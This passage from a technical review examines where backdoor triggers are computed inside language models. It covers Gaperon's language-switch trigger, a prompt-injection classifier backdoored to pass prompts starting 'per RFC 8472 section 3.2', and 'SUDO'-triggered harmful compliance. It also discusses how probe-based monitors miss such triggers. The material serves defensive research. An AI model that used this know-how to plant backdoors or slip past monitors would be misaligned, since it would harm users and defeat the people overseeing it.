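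Kulumba and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from the residual stream whether a text is French or English. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. They classified English text followed by the trigger as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the very end. The model was still about to write French, and corrupting the last position in any of those middle and later layers stopped it. The researchers conclude that the signal travels in directions orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's normal distinction between the two languages, so any defence that looks for French-like activity along that distinction would miss it.

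The researchers' own follow-up test weakens the geometric part of this claim. For each of 30 English-French sentence pairs with the same meaning, they subtracted the English activation from the French one and checked whether the 30 differences pointed the same way. The differences aligned only in layers 0 to 5. In the layers where the trigger is hardest for the probes to detect, the natural French direction is poorly defined, so the signal has no stable axis to be orthogonal to. The researchers therefore rely on the causal experiments.

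Another, simpler explanation is that the probes learned to recognise the language of the preceding text instead of the text to come. The two were always the same in the training sentences, so a probe could have learned either. A triggered prompt is English with some Latin at the end, so a probe for the preceding language would correctly classify it as English, and its output might change only in the last layer, where the stream mostly reflects the next word. Testing the probes on English prompts that ask for a translation into French would help to separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, a monitor built from such probes would have missed this trigger.

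The middle layers may do more than pass the signal along. Restoring the attention output of layer 17 recovered 22% of the effect on average, though with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across prompts. When Kulumba and colleagues stopped the heads from reading the trigger tokens, layers 0 and 17 again appeared critical. One of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found important for both the French and the German trigger is also in layer 17. But zeroing that layer's attention output did not reliably stop the language switch, so the layer's role remains unclear.

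### The last MLP and the last position

The MLP in layer 31 had the largest effect of any single component. Restoring its output in a corrupted run recovered about 62% of the French signal (standard deviation 8 points). Kulumba and colleagues describe this as the readout, the step that converts a signal the probes could not detect into higher logits for French words.

The same signal passes through one component after another, so the components' percentages can overlap and need not add up to 100. The 62% is therefore not a share of the backdoor. The early heads have small effects partly because there are many of them, and partly because each works alongside others that are still corrupted. The last MLP receives the finished signal, and restoring its output tests only whether it is sufficient, not whether it is necessary. In GPT-2 Medium, Lamparth and Reuel looked for modules that the backdoor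 needed and found them in the early layers, so the two results are less contradictory than they appear.

Kulumba and colleagues tested whether the last position was necessary. On triggered prompts, they replaced the residual stream at that position, one layer at a time, with its value from a corrupted run. This eliminated the preference for French whichever layer they chose. Corrupting the other eight trigger positions from layer 28 onwards had almost no effect. They call the last position a serial bottleneck, meaning that the signal cannot bypass it.

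In the final layers, this is true almost by construction, because the model computes the next word's logits from the last position, and overwriting the stream there would disrupt any prediction. The early layers are more informative. After an intervention at layer 5, for instance, the other eight trigger tokens are intact, so later heads could in principle read them again and rebuild the signal, but they evidently don't.

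Some of these numbers depended on the corruption method. Kulumba and colleagues first replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise, but in six of ten examples they inspected, the model then produced repeated characters, code fragments or other nonsense instead of English. They repeated the main measurements using the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of". The last MLP's contribution and the importance of the last position hardly changed. With noise, the bottleneck test had removed more than 100% of the French signal. Given median logit differences of +5.5 for triggered runs and −0.9 for noise-corrupted runs, removing 108%, for example, would leave a difference of about −1.4, further from French than the corrupted run. With common words, the test removed around 95%, so the excess came from the noise.

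The estimate of which layer assembles the trigger also depends on the method. As noted earlier, restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered far more of the effect with common words than with noise, because the later heads need usable input from the other trigger positions and noise ruins it. Lasnier and colleagues, who used realistic fake triggers, placed the assembly at around layers 2 to 4. It probably happens a little earlier than the noise-based curve suggests.

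The bottleneck position carries the trigger's signal along with everything else the model needs to continue the text, so corrupting it to disable the backdoor can produce nonsense with either method. Kulumba and colleagues did not measure this damage systematically or establish whether one could remove the trigger's signal without harming the model's normal French.

### Features that detect the trigger and features that control the switch

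Antoun and colleagues looked for something smaller to edit than the entire stream at one position. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

The vector b is constant, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each h measures how strongly that direction is present. Most h values are zero for any given token. A feature is a direction together with its activation h, and ideally each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as French text or the Latin trigger.

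To find features that *detect* the trigger, Antoun and colleagues compared activations at the last trigger token with those on ordinary translation requests and on samples of the pretraining data. The translation requests help to exclude features that respond to any change of language. They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of its activations that occur on triggered prompts) and recall (the share of triggered prompts on which it activates):

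F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A feature that is active on every triggered prompt and nowhere else has an F1 of 1.

The researchers separately tested whether a feature *controls* the behaviour, using two interventions. In ablation, they replaced the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, zeroed up to ten of the best detectors, and checked whether the model still switched language. They counted the result only if the reconstruction alone had preserved the switch on at least half of the prompts. In steering, they added one feature's direction to the activations on prompts without a trigger and checked whether the model switched anyway.

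The table shows results for layer 15 of the 8B model. Each row describes one autoencoder, and the autoencoders' training data included extra triggered examples. The last two columns give the share of 100 prompts that the model continued in the target language.

| Trigger | Activations | Best F1 | With steering, no trigger | With trigger, before → after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.000 | 0.01 | 0.97 → 1.00 |
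| French | MLP output | 1.000 | 0.02 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| French | Residual stream | 0.999 | 0.89 | 0.82 → 0.03 |
| German | Attention output | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.93 → 0.96 |
| German | MLP output | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.94 → 0.90 |
| German | Residual stream | 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.92 → 0.00 |

Every row has a nearly perfect detector, but only features in the residual stream gave real control over the switch. They could suppress it for both French and German, but could induce it only for French. The two residual-stream rows describe the same autoencoder, and its best detector is the same feature for both triggers. That feature evidently responds to something the two phrases have in common, so its activation alone can't determine which language follows.

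Features in the early attention heads or the last MLP might well control the switch. Kulumba and colleagues had found the important steps there, but in the 8B model Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on attention and MLP outputs only at layers 15 and 26. The residual stream at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have written, including the trigger signal assembled in layers 3 to 7. The attention and MLP outputs at layer 15 contain only what that layer adds, so removing a feature from them leaves the existing signal in place.

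Control over the language switch also depended on the autoencoder's settings. Antoun and colleagues trained four autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 15, varying the dictionary size and the number of features that could be active at once. Only one allowed effective steering for the French trigger. With another, ablation reduced the French rate from 0.89 to 0.28, but steering could not induce French. The remaining two had features that detected the trigger perfectly, but their reconstructions stopped the model from switching languages even with no features removed, so they could not be used to test control.

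In the 1B model, the effect of ablation depended heavily on the autoencoder's training data. At layer 8, autoencoders trained on the normal data mixture produced a French feature that switched 98% of prompts to French when added, but the best ablation lowered the triggered rate by only 5 percentage points. With an autoencoder trained on extra triggered examples, ablation at the same layer of the same model lowered the rate by at least 80 points. A failed ablation may therefore mean only that the autoencoder had no suitable feature, or that it split the signal among features the researchers did not remove.

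Conversely, a poor detector can still allow good control. At layer 12 of the 1B model, the best F1 for German was only 0.246, but ablation there lowered the German rate by up to 86 points. Each figure is the best from a group of autoencoders, so the two may come from different ones. An auditor who ranked layers by F1 would have skipped this layer.

In the last layer of the 8B model, the features respond to French output more than to the trigger. The best one was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on such prompts, which gives an F1 of 0.32. It mainly promotes common French function words. A gradient-based estimate ranked it among the features with the most influence on the French logits, but steering with it or with the other candidates in that layer produced French at most 3% of the time. Removing all three candidates changed the rate of French output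 on triggered prompts from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues argue that the output language is already determined by that layer and that the features only reflect it.

They also trained autoencoders on data from which they had removed the trigger, to simulate an auditor who doesn't know the phrase. At layer 15, one residual-stream feature from these autoencoders switched 91% of untriggered prompts to French, and another switched 93% to German. A single direction can evidently switch the model to German if the autoencoder has learned the right one. This complicates Antoun and colleagues' explanation for the failure of German steering in the table, that the model saw too little German in training for a single direction to bring it out.

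But the features that make a model write German are not necessarily the ones its backdoor uses. These autoencoders' reconstructions already reduced the triggered French rate to 0.16 and the German rate to zero, so ablating features could not show whether the trigger relied on them. At layer 26 the test was valid, and the best ablations lowered the French rate from 0.75 to 0.39 and the German rate from 0.92 to 0.39. However, the researchers needed triggered prompts to choose which features to remove, so an auditor who didn't know the phrase could not have made that selection.

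### How far the Gaperon results extend

All three studies examine one model family, and their teams overlap with the team that built it. The complete three-stage account covers only one trigger in one model. Kulumba and colleagues also tried the German trigger but got noisy, uninterpretable patching results. They attribute this to the model's weak German, since German made up less than 1% of the training data. Yet the German trigger works on 98.3% of documents in that model, so the noise may come partly from the measurements, which depend on probes and lists of typical words, and not from the backdoor itself.

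Switching languages is a convenient harmless behaviour to study because software can identify the output language, but it may also make the mechanism unusually simple. Gaperon is fluent in French, and its trigger only has to select an ability that the model uses all the time. Antoun and colleagues point out that a dangerous backdoor might have to activate a behaviour that safety training normally suppresses, which could involve other layers and positions. These results also do not establish that a trigger added by fine-tuning would use the same mechanism.

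There is better evidence that the two language triggers share part of their mechanism, especially in larger models. The Jaccard index between the French and German trigger heads was 0.18 in the 1B model, 0.33 in the 8B and 0.43 in the 24B. Antoun and colleagues found the same tendency among strong detectors (features with an F1 of at least 0.8) in the residual stream. The two triggers shared at least one such feature in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared in the 8B model, and in none of the 10 in the 1B model.

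Bouger and colleagues reached a similar result by further training. They added six more backdoors to the 8B model and then trained it to ignore one trigger at a time. Training it to ignore either language trigger also disabled the other. It also weakened one of the new backdoors, the one that makes the model write in lower case, and training against that backdoor weakened both language triggers. A backdoor from pretraining can therefore interact with one added later. The backdoors may share components. However, all the triggers were phrases of three unusual words, and Bouger and colleagues caution that the model may have learned to ignore such phrases in general.

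## Attention heads or MLPs: conflicting results from fine-tuned models

In the Gaperon model, attention heads assemble the French trigger and the last MLP does most of the conversion into French. Researchers who study backdoors added by fine-tuning have tended to credit either attention heads or MLPs. One study finds the response to the trigger in the MLPs of the middle and late layers, with almost no role for attention. Several others find it in a few dozen attention heads. The two studies that disagree most both used rank-16 LoRA adapters on all seven projections, so the choice of weights to train can't explain their disagreement.

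### A classifier that needs its later MLPs

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, by Travis Lelle, concerns a 28-layer Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to label user prompts as injections (attempts to slip unwanted instructions to an AI system) or as benign. If a prompt begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standards document, the backdoored version labels it benign whatever it contains.

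Lelle compared one backdoored adapter with a clean one trained for the same task. Lelle ran both models on the same 30 injection prompts, each preceded by the trigger, and replaced the backdoored model's outputs from one type of projection in four consecutive layers with the clean model's outputs from the same places. Lelle then repeated this with the four-layer window moved along the network. With nothing replaced, the backdoored model classified 22 of the 30 prompts as benign, a trigger response of 0.733.

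| Projection replaced | Lowest trigger response | Layers in that window | Average over 25 windows | Windows below 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (attention) | 0.467 | 20–23 | 0.605 | 0 |
| Gate (MLP) | 0.100 | 17–20 | 0.371 | 6 |
| Down (MLP) | 0.033 | 18–21 | 0.276 | 13 |

Lelle concludes that the MLPs in roughly layers 14 to 25 jointly carry the trigger response and that the attention values play no causal part. The evidence for the MLPs is strong for this pair of adapters, but the claim about attention goes too far. Replacing the value projection's output at its most sensitive window reduced the number of prompts showing the response from 22 to 14, and Lelle did not patch the query, key or attention output projections.

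Another limit of this kind of patching is that it finds steps that backdoor training altered but can miss steps that training reused from the base model. Both models receive the trigger as input, so the clean model's value vectors still contain information about the token "RFC". If the backdoored model uses heads inherited from the base model to move that information to the position where the answer begins, replacing its value vectors with the clean model's would leave the information mostly intact.

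### Where the weights changed most

Lelle also measured how far training had moved each matrix:

size of change = ‖BA‖ / √(inputs × outputs)

Here BA is the adapter's update, and ‖BA‖ is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by the square root of the number of entries gives the root-mean-square change per weight, so matrices of different shapes can be compared. Clean adapters also change the weights, because they have to learn the classification task. On average, the 30 backdoored adapters changed them slightly more than the 4 clean ones. In the MLP, the excess was 2.91% for the gate projection, 2.61% for the up projection and 1.87% for the down projection. In attention, it ranged from 0.40% (value) to 1.40% (output).

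The gate projection grew most, but patching had the strongest effect at the down projection. In an earlier version of the paper, Lelle inferred from the growth figures that the trigger response ran through the gate projection, but withdrew that claim after the patching experiment.

The patching result doesn't show that changes to the down projection's weights matter more than changes to the gate's, though. The down projection is the last step of the MLP, so replacing its output removes the effects of changes to the gate and up matrices as well as the down matrix. To compare the weights themselves, one could put the clean adapter's gate matrices into the backdoored model, and then do the same with the down matrices.

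In a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the ranking by growth changed. The up projection grew most (1.61%), followed by the attention output projection (1.06%). The down and gate projections grew less. In the three adapters with the most triggered training examples, the down projection grew least of the seven projections. Lelle expects patching to show that the down projection still has the largest causal effect, but has not run that test on the larger model.

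Lelle also used the growth figures to detect backdoored adapters without running them, by taking the standard deviation of the size of change across all 196 adapted matrices. Lelle scored this statistic by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 1.000 on the 1.5B model but only 0.65 on the 7B model, where none of the 19 statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70.

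The reason is that differences between training runs in the larger model were bigger than the effect of the backdoor. In the smaller model, the backdoor raised the statistic by about four times its standard deviation among clean adapters. In the larger one, the shift was only a quarter of a standard deviation. Adapters trained with random seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00 (in units of 10⁻⁵), and those trained with seed 42 between 6.23 and 6.42, whether or not they had a backdoor. Lelle attributes this to the adapters' random starting values. But the seed also determined the order of the training data and which examples were triggered, so the starting values may not be the only cause.

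### Ranking heads by their effect

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, looked for the attention heads responsible for backdoor behaviour in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. They gave each model three backdoors, one at a time. Lines of verse around a sports article made the model classify it as "World". The phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start of a request produced a fixed refusal. The word "SUDO" at a random place in a harmful request made the model comply.

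To score a head, the researchers averaged its output at the last token of triggered prompts. They then ran the model on prompts without the trigger, substituted this average for the head's own output, and measured how much more probable the hidden reply became:

score = P(reply, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(reply)^(1/n)

Taking the nth root of the probability of an n-token reply gives a typical probability per token, so long replies don't automatically score lower. If a two-token reply has a probability of 0.04 normally and 0.16 after the replacement, the head's score is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. A head in layer 30 of Llama scored close to 0.2 for the fixed refusal, while most heads scored near zero.

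The score measures only whether a head's signal at the last token is sufficient to promote the reply. A head that helps to assemble the trigger earlier in the prompt can be essential and still score zero. To test whether the highest-scoring heads are necessary, Yu, Zhou and colleagues set those heads' outputs to zero on triggered prompts. Llama has 1,024 heads, so 32 heads are about 3%.

| Model and backdoor | No heads removed | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
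|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, wrong label | 100% | 95.16% | 29.03% | 9.68% |
| Llama, fixed refusal | 100% | 99.22% | 98.44% | 69.53% |
| Llama, harmful compliance | 75.78% | 11.72% | 7.81% | 3.52% |
| Qwen, wrong label | 91.94% | 85.48% | 59.68% | 30.65% |
| Qwen, fixed refusal | 100% | 87.50% | 82.42% | 90.62% |
| Qwen, harmful compliance | 78.91% | 77.34% | 66.80% | 54.30% |

Yu, Zhou and colleagues put the reduction at over 90% in their abstract and repeat that figure in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, a later version of the paper. That figure holds for two of the six cases, both in Llama. In Qwen, removing 32 heads barely affected the fixed refusal, and more than half of the harmful compliance remained.

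The reduction in Llama's harmful compliance is the most convincing result. The researchers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success for the backdoor, so an ablation that only made the model produce nonsense would have left the success rate high. The ablation could still have made the model more likely to refuse any request, which only a test on harmless requests would reveal. For the other two backdoors, any damage that stops the model from producing the expected label or sentence looks like a successful removal.

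*Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the fixed-refusal experiment on prompts outside the training data. With 32 heads removed, the exact refusal appeared on 65.23% of triggered prompts in Llama and 74.22% in Qwen. But when another language model classified the answers, about 99% of Llama's were refusals of some kind. Many began with a variation such as "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". The heads apparently influenced the wording of the refusal far more than the decision to refuse.

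In Qwen, the ablation restored some good answers, but removing two or more heads made answers to ordinary prompts worse before it did much to suppress the backdoor.

A head in layer 30 that helps produce the reply can score highly without controlling the behaviour, much like the features Antoun and colleagues found in Gaperon's last layer.

### Letting an optimiser choose the components

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attaches an on-off switch to every component and trains the switches by gradient descent, instead of ranking components one at a time. The objective rewards normal answers with and without the trigger, and penalises each component switched off. Each switch has an underlying number z, and its component stays on if sigmoid(z) is above 0.5. A hard threshold has no useful gradient, so the method uses the on-off value when running the model and treats the switch as a smooth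 function when updating z.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. A nonsense Latin phrase triggered a refusal, the letters "cf" triggered harmful compliance, and a poetic writing style triggered a wrong label. The main experiments switched off "neurons", which the paper defines broadly as single outputs of a weight matrix, in attention as well as in the MLPs. Switching off 0.08–0.42% of them reduced trigger success from 85.6–100% to 0.0–15.2% on the kind of data used for training. The poetic style was the hardest trigger to remove from Llama, where it still worked on 30.1% of examples from another news dataset.

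For Llama's refusal backdoor, Yu, Fu and colleagues also varied which components the method could remove. The similarity scores in the table are ROUGE scores, which measure overlap in wording with a reference answer.

| Components removed | Trigger success, same dataset | Trigger success, new dataset | Similarity of triggered answers to reference | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 2.9 | 72.5 |
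| 0.42% of neurons, attention and MLP | 0.0% | 0.4% | 52.7 | 72.0 |
| 3.61% of heads | 6.6% | 14.4% | 63.4 | 72.9 |
| 1.37% of heads and 0.59% of MLP neurons | 0.8% | 1.6% | 74.6 | 65.1 |

Removing heads alone was almost enough, and it did not lower the maths score. In *Backdoor Attribution*, removing a similar share of heads left a comparable refusal behaviour 69.53% effective, even by the exact-wording measure. The models and triggers differ, but how the heads were selected probably matters too. When several heads carry the same signal, as in the OR gate, ranking heads individually can miss some of them, whereas an optimiser that trains all the switches together can learn to turn off the whole group.

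These figures show where an intervention works. They are weaker evidence about where the computation happens, because an optimiser with so many switches can find any combination that blocks the reply, including one that the trigger doesn't normally use. For example, the researchers also searched for a small circuit that could produce the refusal with everything else switched off, and found one containing about 1.7% of Llama's neurons. With only that circuit active, the model refused on every triggered prompt and on almost none of the others.

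Yu, Fu and colleagues report that this circuit and the cleaned model share 1.70% of all neurons, which is nearly the whole circuit, although they argue that the circuit barely overlaps with the rest of the model. Nearly all the neurons that suffice for the refusal are therefore still switched on in the model that no longer refuses. The 0.42% whose removal stops the refusal are mostly different neurons, so the sufficient and necessary neurons differ here, as they can in the logic-gate examples.

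### Making one head's attention uniform

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report much larger effects from single heads. They ablate a head by making it give equal weight to every position it can attend to, so it still moves information but can no longer select a particular token. They applied this to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with a backdoor that puts "Aha" before the answer to a sentiment question when the prompt contains "Current year 2024".

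In the most sensitive layers, ablating one head reduced the success of this trigger by 40% on average. For two other triggers, which the researchers added themselves, the average reductions were 54% and 48%, and the full range was 38% to 60%. By comparison, the largest drop from removing the top-ranked head in *Backdoor Attribution* was from a 75.78% success rate to 60.94%.

The effects are also surprisingly similar from head to head. For "Current year 2024", the smallest reduction was 39.8% and the largest 43.2%. In a Llama 2 model with a different backdoor, planted through training on human feedback, the reduction averaged 97% across the heads in layer 5 and also across those in layer 11, but only 22% in layer 6. If a few specialised heads carried the trigger, ablating most heads in a layer would make little difference. Either nearly every head in layer 5 is indispensable, or flattening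 one head's attention disturbs the whole layer. Running the same ablation on ordinary tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

The most sensitive layer for a given trigger can also change with further training. After Lin and colleagues trained the extra triggers into the Qwen model, the most sensitive layer for "Current year 2024" moved from 18 to 4, and ablating a single head in layer 4 reduced the trigger's success by 94% on average. The extra training also tended to replace the original reply with the one the researchers had taught, so the shift may partly reflect where the new behaviour is located.

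Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, found correlational evidence that attention plays a role. They compared how different heads distribute their attention over the prompt in three backdoored Llama 2 models. The 99th percentile of the similarity between heads rose from 0.89–0.93 on ordinary prompts to 0.97–0.995 on triggered ones. Jin and colleagues think many heads converge on the trigger. However, they measured attention from tokens the model had already generated, so some of the similarity could come from writing the hidden reply.

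### Whether the results conflict

If the work is divided as in Gaperon, with heads carrying the trigger's signal and MLPs converting it into the hidden reply, removing either will stop the behaviour. The two sets of results would contradict each other only if one of them showed that the other kind of component was dispensable. None of the studies tested both kinds on equal terms:

| Study | Test of attention alone | Test of MLPs alone | What replaced the original activation |
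|---|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | value projection only | gate and down projections | the clean model's, on the same triggered prompt |
| *Backdoor Attribution* | all heads | none | average from triggered prompts (scoring), zero (removal) |
| *SafeSeek* | all heads | none | zero |
| *Backdoor Collapse* | single heads | none | output under uniform attention |

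Lamparth and Reuel did ablate attention and MLP modules in the same way and found that early MLPs mattered most, but in much smaller models with simple triggers.

Much of the disagreement may come from what each study substitutes for the original activations. Lelle's clean model also receives the trigger, so patching shows what backdoor training changed. Setting a head to zero removes everything it does, including what it already did in the base model. A head that already copied unusual tokens to the end of the prompt before backdoor training could therefore look unimportant in Lelle's experiment and essential in the others. The tasks also differ, since Lelle's model only chooses between two labels, while the head studies include complete refusals and answers to harmful requests.

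Some of the evidence from *Backdoor Attribution* fits a division of labour. Yu, Zhou and colleagues summed the 32 top-ranked heads' average outputs on triggered prompts and inserted the result into the residual stream at the last token of prompts without a trigger. At layer 5, this raised Llama's harmful compliance from 0% to 85.16%. From layer 27 onwards, it had almost no effect for any of the backdoors. Later layers evidently have to process the heads' combined output before it can produce the reply. Those layers contain both heads and MLPs, so the experiment doesn't show which of them do the processing. The residual stream also tends to grow with depth, so a vector of fixed size may have less influence in the last layers.

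Subtracting the same vector on triggered prompts can suppress the backdoor, but the best layer depends on the measure. For Llama's fixed refusal, the LessWrong post identifies layer 20 as best for eliminating the exact sentence, but the model gave about ten times as many good answers when the vector was subtracted at layer 11.

A direct comparison would need several backdoored models, each with a matching control model trained on the same prompts but with normal answers. In each layer, researchers could replace the complete output of either the attention or the MLP, separately at the trigger's position and at the last position. Replacements from a prompt without the trigger would show which components the behaviour passes through, and replacements from the control model would show which steps the backdoor training changed. The scoring would have to count reworded versions of the hidden reply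 and include ordinary prompts, to distinguish removing the backdoor from damaging the model.

Path patching, which Lelle names as a next step, could then test whether the heads pass a signal to later MLPs that convert it into the hidden behaviour. This method changes what one component receives from another and leaves its other inputs alone. During a triggered run, the later MLPs would receive the heads' outputs from an untriggered run, while the heads' direct contribution to the logits stayed the same. The hidden behaviour should disappear if the MLPs convert the signal, and survive if the heads produce it directly.

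A less demanding test would be to repeat the SafeSeek search on the same refusal backdoor with switches on the MLP neurons only. If this search failed, even though the search over heads succeeded, that would be evidence against the MLPs playing an essential role. Success would be consistent with the division of labour but would not prove it, because the optimiser might have found another way to block the reply.

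## What adapters on attention, on MLPs or on a few layers can learn

Lelle and *Backdoor Attribution* reach different conclusions about models in which training could change all seven projections. Their results don't show whether a model could learn the same trigger if training changed only its attention matrices or only its MLPs. One could test this by training three copies of a model on the same trigger data, one with an attention-only adapter, one with an MLP-only adapter and one with an adapter on every matrix, and comparing the trigger success rates. No published study seems to have done this. The closest is the freezing test by Lamparth and Reuel, whose toy models learned a weaker backdoor when their MLPs were frozen, though the embeddings apparently stayed trainable.

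The rest of the evidence is indirect. Much of it comes from ordinary tasks with no trigger at all.

### Cutting a trigger adapter in half

In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that two backdoors weakened most when they removed the MLP part of a finished adapter, but they removed the attention matrices only one type at a time.

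A comparison like this can mislead if one part of the adapter is much larger than the other. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tests a defence that projects certain directions out of a trained adapter. Before the edit, the trigger worked on 60.4% of prompts. Editing only the MLP modules reduced this to 0.0%, and editing only the attention modules reduced it to 46.2%. But the MLP edit changed the adapter by 16.22% of its norm, and the attention edit changed it by only 2.33%. With edits of equal size, the trigger worked on 30.4% of prompts after the MLP edit and 46.2% after the attention edit, so the gap shrank from 46 percentage points to 16.

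Depth made a bigger difference than the type of module. At the same edit size, treating only the last third of the network (layers 16 to 23) left a success rate of 12.5%. Treating only the first third raised the rate to 70.8%, and treating only the middle third raised it to 66.7%. Either treatment also made the model produce the hidden reply on 66.7% of clean prompts, up from 8.3%.

Neither study shows what the attention matrices could have learned alone. When training can change every weight, it tends to put the association wherever that reduces the error fastest. The matrices it changed less might still have learned the task if they had been the only ones trained.

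### Facts, refusals and reasoning

Researchers have trained restricted adapters separately for ordinary tasks. In *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter per document on questions and answers generated from its text. They then asked the model about the document while withholding some or all of it. They used 20 stories and 20 patient records, with Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and scored the answers by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording from 0 to 1.

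Attention-only adapters did worst throughout, trailing MLP-only adapters by 0.02 to 0.09. Adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters made almost no difference. With the document withheld completely, MLP-only adapters scored 0.207 on the stories and 0.231 on the patient records, while adapters on all matrices scored 0.208 and 0.221.

Zuo, Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the adapters store facts in the MLPs. That fits the results, but the MLP-only adapters probably also had more capacity. If every adapter used the study's default rank of 16, the MLP-only ones had more trainable parameters because the MLP matrices are larger. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, adapting the three MLP matrices takes 3 × (4,096 + 14,336) = 55,296 parameters per unit of rank, and adapting the four attention matrices takes 26,624, so at the same rank an MLP-only adapter is about twice the size of an attention-only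 one.

The attention-only adapters learned something. With no document in the prompt, the default MLP-only adapters beat the unadapted model by at least about 0.13, and the attention-only adapters scored at most 0.09 below the MLP-only ones. The attention-only adapters therefore beat the unadapted model by at least about 0.04.

A model can seemingly learn to refuse harmful requests without adapters on attention. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained reasoning models to refuse such requests and measured how much of their skill in maths, science and coding they kept. In a 14-billion-parameter model with rank-1 adapters, adapting only the MLPs gave about the same balance of safety and reasoning as adapting both attention and MLPs. Adapting only the up projection often matched adapting the full MLP and beat it on two coding benchmarks,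 while adapting only the gate projection or only the down projection did worse. When only the up projection was trained, adapting 16 middle layers out of 48 worked better than adapting 16 early or 16 late ones.

Refusing harmful requests resembles a trigger-conditioned behaviour, because whether the model refuses depends on the topic of the request. However, the study had no attention-only condition, so it shows that MLP-only adapters are sufficient but not that attention-only adapters are insufficient. The score also combines refusal and reasoning, so a configuration could do badly because it failed to learn refusal or because it learned refusal at the expense of reasoning.

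*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on 1,000 worked solutions by a reasoning model, training a single rank-1 adapter on all seven projections. It then switched off either all the attention parts of the adapter or all the MLP parts.

| Benchmark | Base model | Whole adapter | Attention parts removed | MLP parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
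| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 36.7% | 13.3% |
| MATH500 (maths) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 84.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 51.5% | 50.5% |

Removing the MLP parts lowered scores more on every benchmark, but the size of the gap varied widely. On GPQA it is one percentage point, or two questions out of 198. On AIME it is large in percentage terms, but amounts to seven problems because the test has only 30. The MLP parts also held three quarters of the adapter's trainable parameters, again because the MLP matrices are larger.

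The adapter's MLP and attention parts also depended on each other. On AIME, the MLP parts alone kept half of the adapter's gain over the base model, while the attention parts alone scored below the base model. On GPQA, the MLP parts kept 28% of the gain and the attention parts kept 17%. On both benchmarks, the separate gains add up to less than half of the whole adapter's gain. This may only mean that the parts had adjusted to each other during training. An attention-only adapter trained from the start would not have that problem, and could do considerably better than the attention parts of this one.

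### How frozen MLPs can carry a change made in attention

An attention-only adapter can still change what the frozen MLPs do, because it changes their input. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) measured how much of such an adapter's effect passes through the MLPs. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which has 24 layers, on four ordinary datasets: English instructions, Chinese instructions, code and dialogue. Their rank-8 adapters changed only the query, key and value matrices. The MLP weights and the attention output projection stayed frozen, so training changed none of the matrices that write to the residual stream.

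For each layer, the researchers intervened on the output of either the attention part or the MLP. They recorded how far this moved the probability p of the adapted model's preferred next token:

score = |p(adapted model) − p(adapted model with one output altered)|

If the probability falls from 0.70 to 0.55, the block scores 0.15. A rise to 0.85 would give the same score, because the formula ignores the direction of the change. MLPs accounted for 58.4% of the total score across all layers, and attention for 41.6%. The MLP share ranged from 57.3% to 59.5% across datasets.

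The researchers also switched off the adapter on one type of attention matrix at a time. The value matrices accounted for about 46% of the effect within attention, and the query and key matrices for about 27% each. Training therefore changed both which positions the heads attended to (through the query and key matrices) and what they copied from there (through the value matrices).

The toy layer from the first section shows how a frozen MLP can get such a high score. Its hidden unit B reads a context direction and writes the behaviour, so that B = max(0, c), where c is the amount of the context direction in its input. Suppose both of B's weights are frozen and an attention head comes before it. The head already attends to the trigger, and training changes its value matrix so that it copies 3 units of the context direction to the position where the answer begins. B then receives c = 3 and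 writes 3 units of the behaviour, as it would for a genuine context.

Replacing B's output with 0, its value without the adapter, removes the behaviour. Replacing the head's output with its value without the adapter does the same. Each replacement changes the behaviour by 3, so each component scores 3 and the MLP gets 50% of the total, even though only attention was trained. If a second frozen MLP had to process B's output before the behaviour appeared, all three components would score 3 and the MLP share would rise to 67%. The MLP share can therefore be high simply because the signal passes through several MLPs on its way out.

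A more serious problem with the 58.4% is that the MLP share was about the same before fine-tuning. Zuo, Huang and Wang report in an appendix that, without any adapter, it was 58.1% for English instructions, 60.0% for code and 56.2% for dialogue. As with the zeroed heads in *Backdoor Attribution*, the intervention probably also removed what each block already did in the base model.

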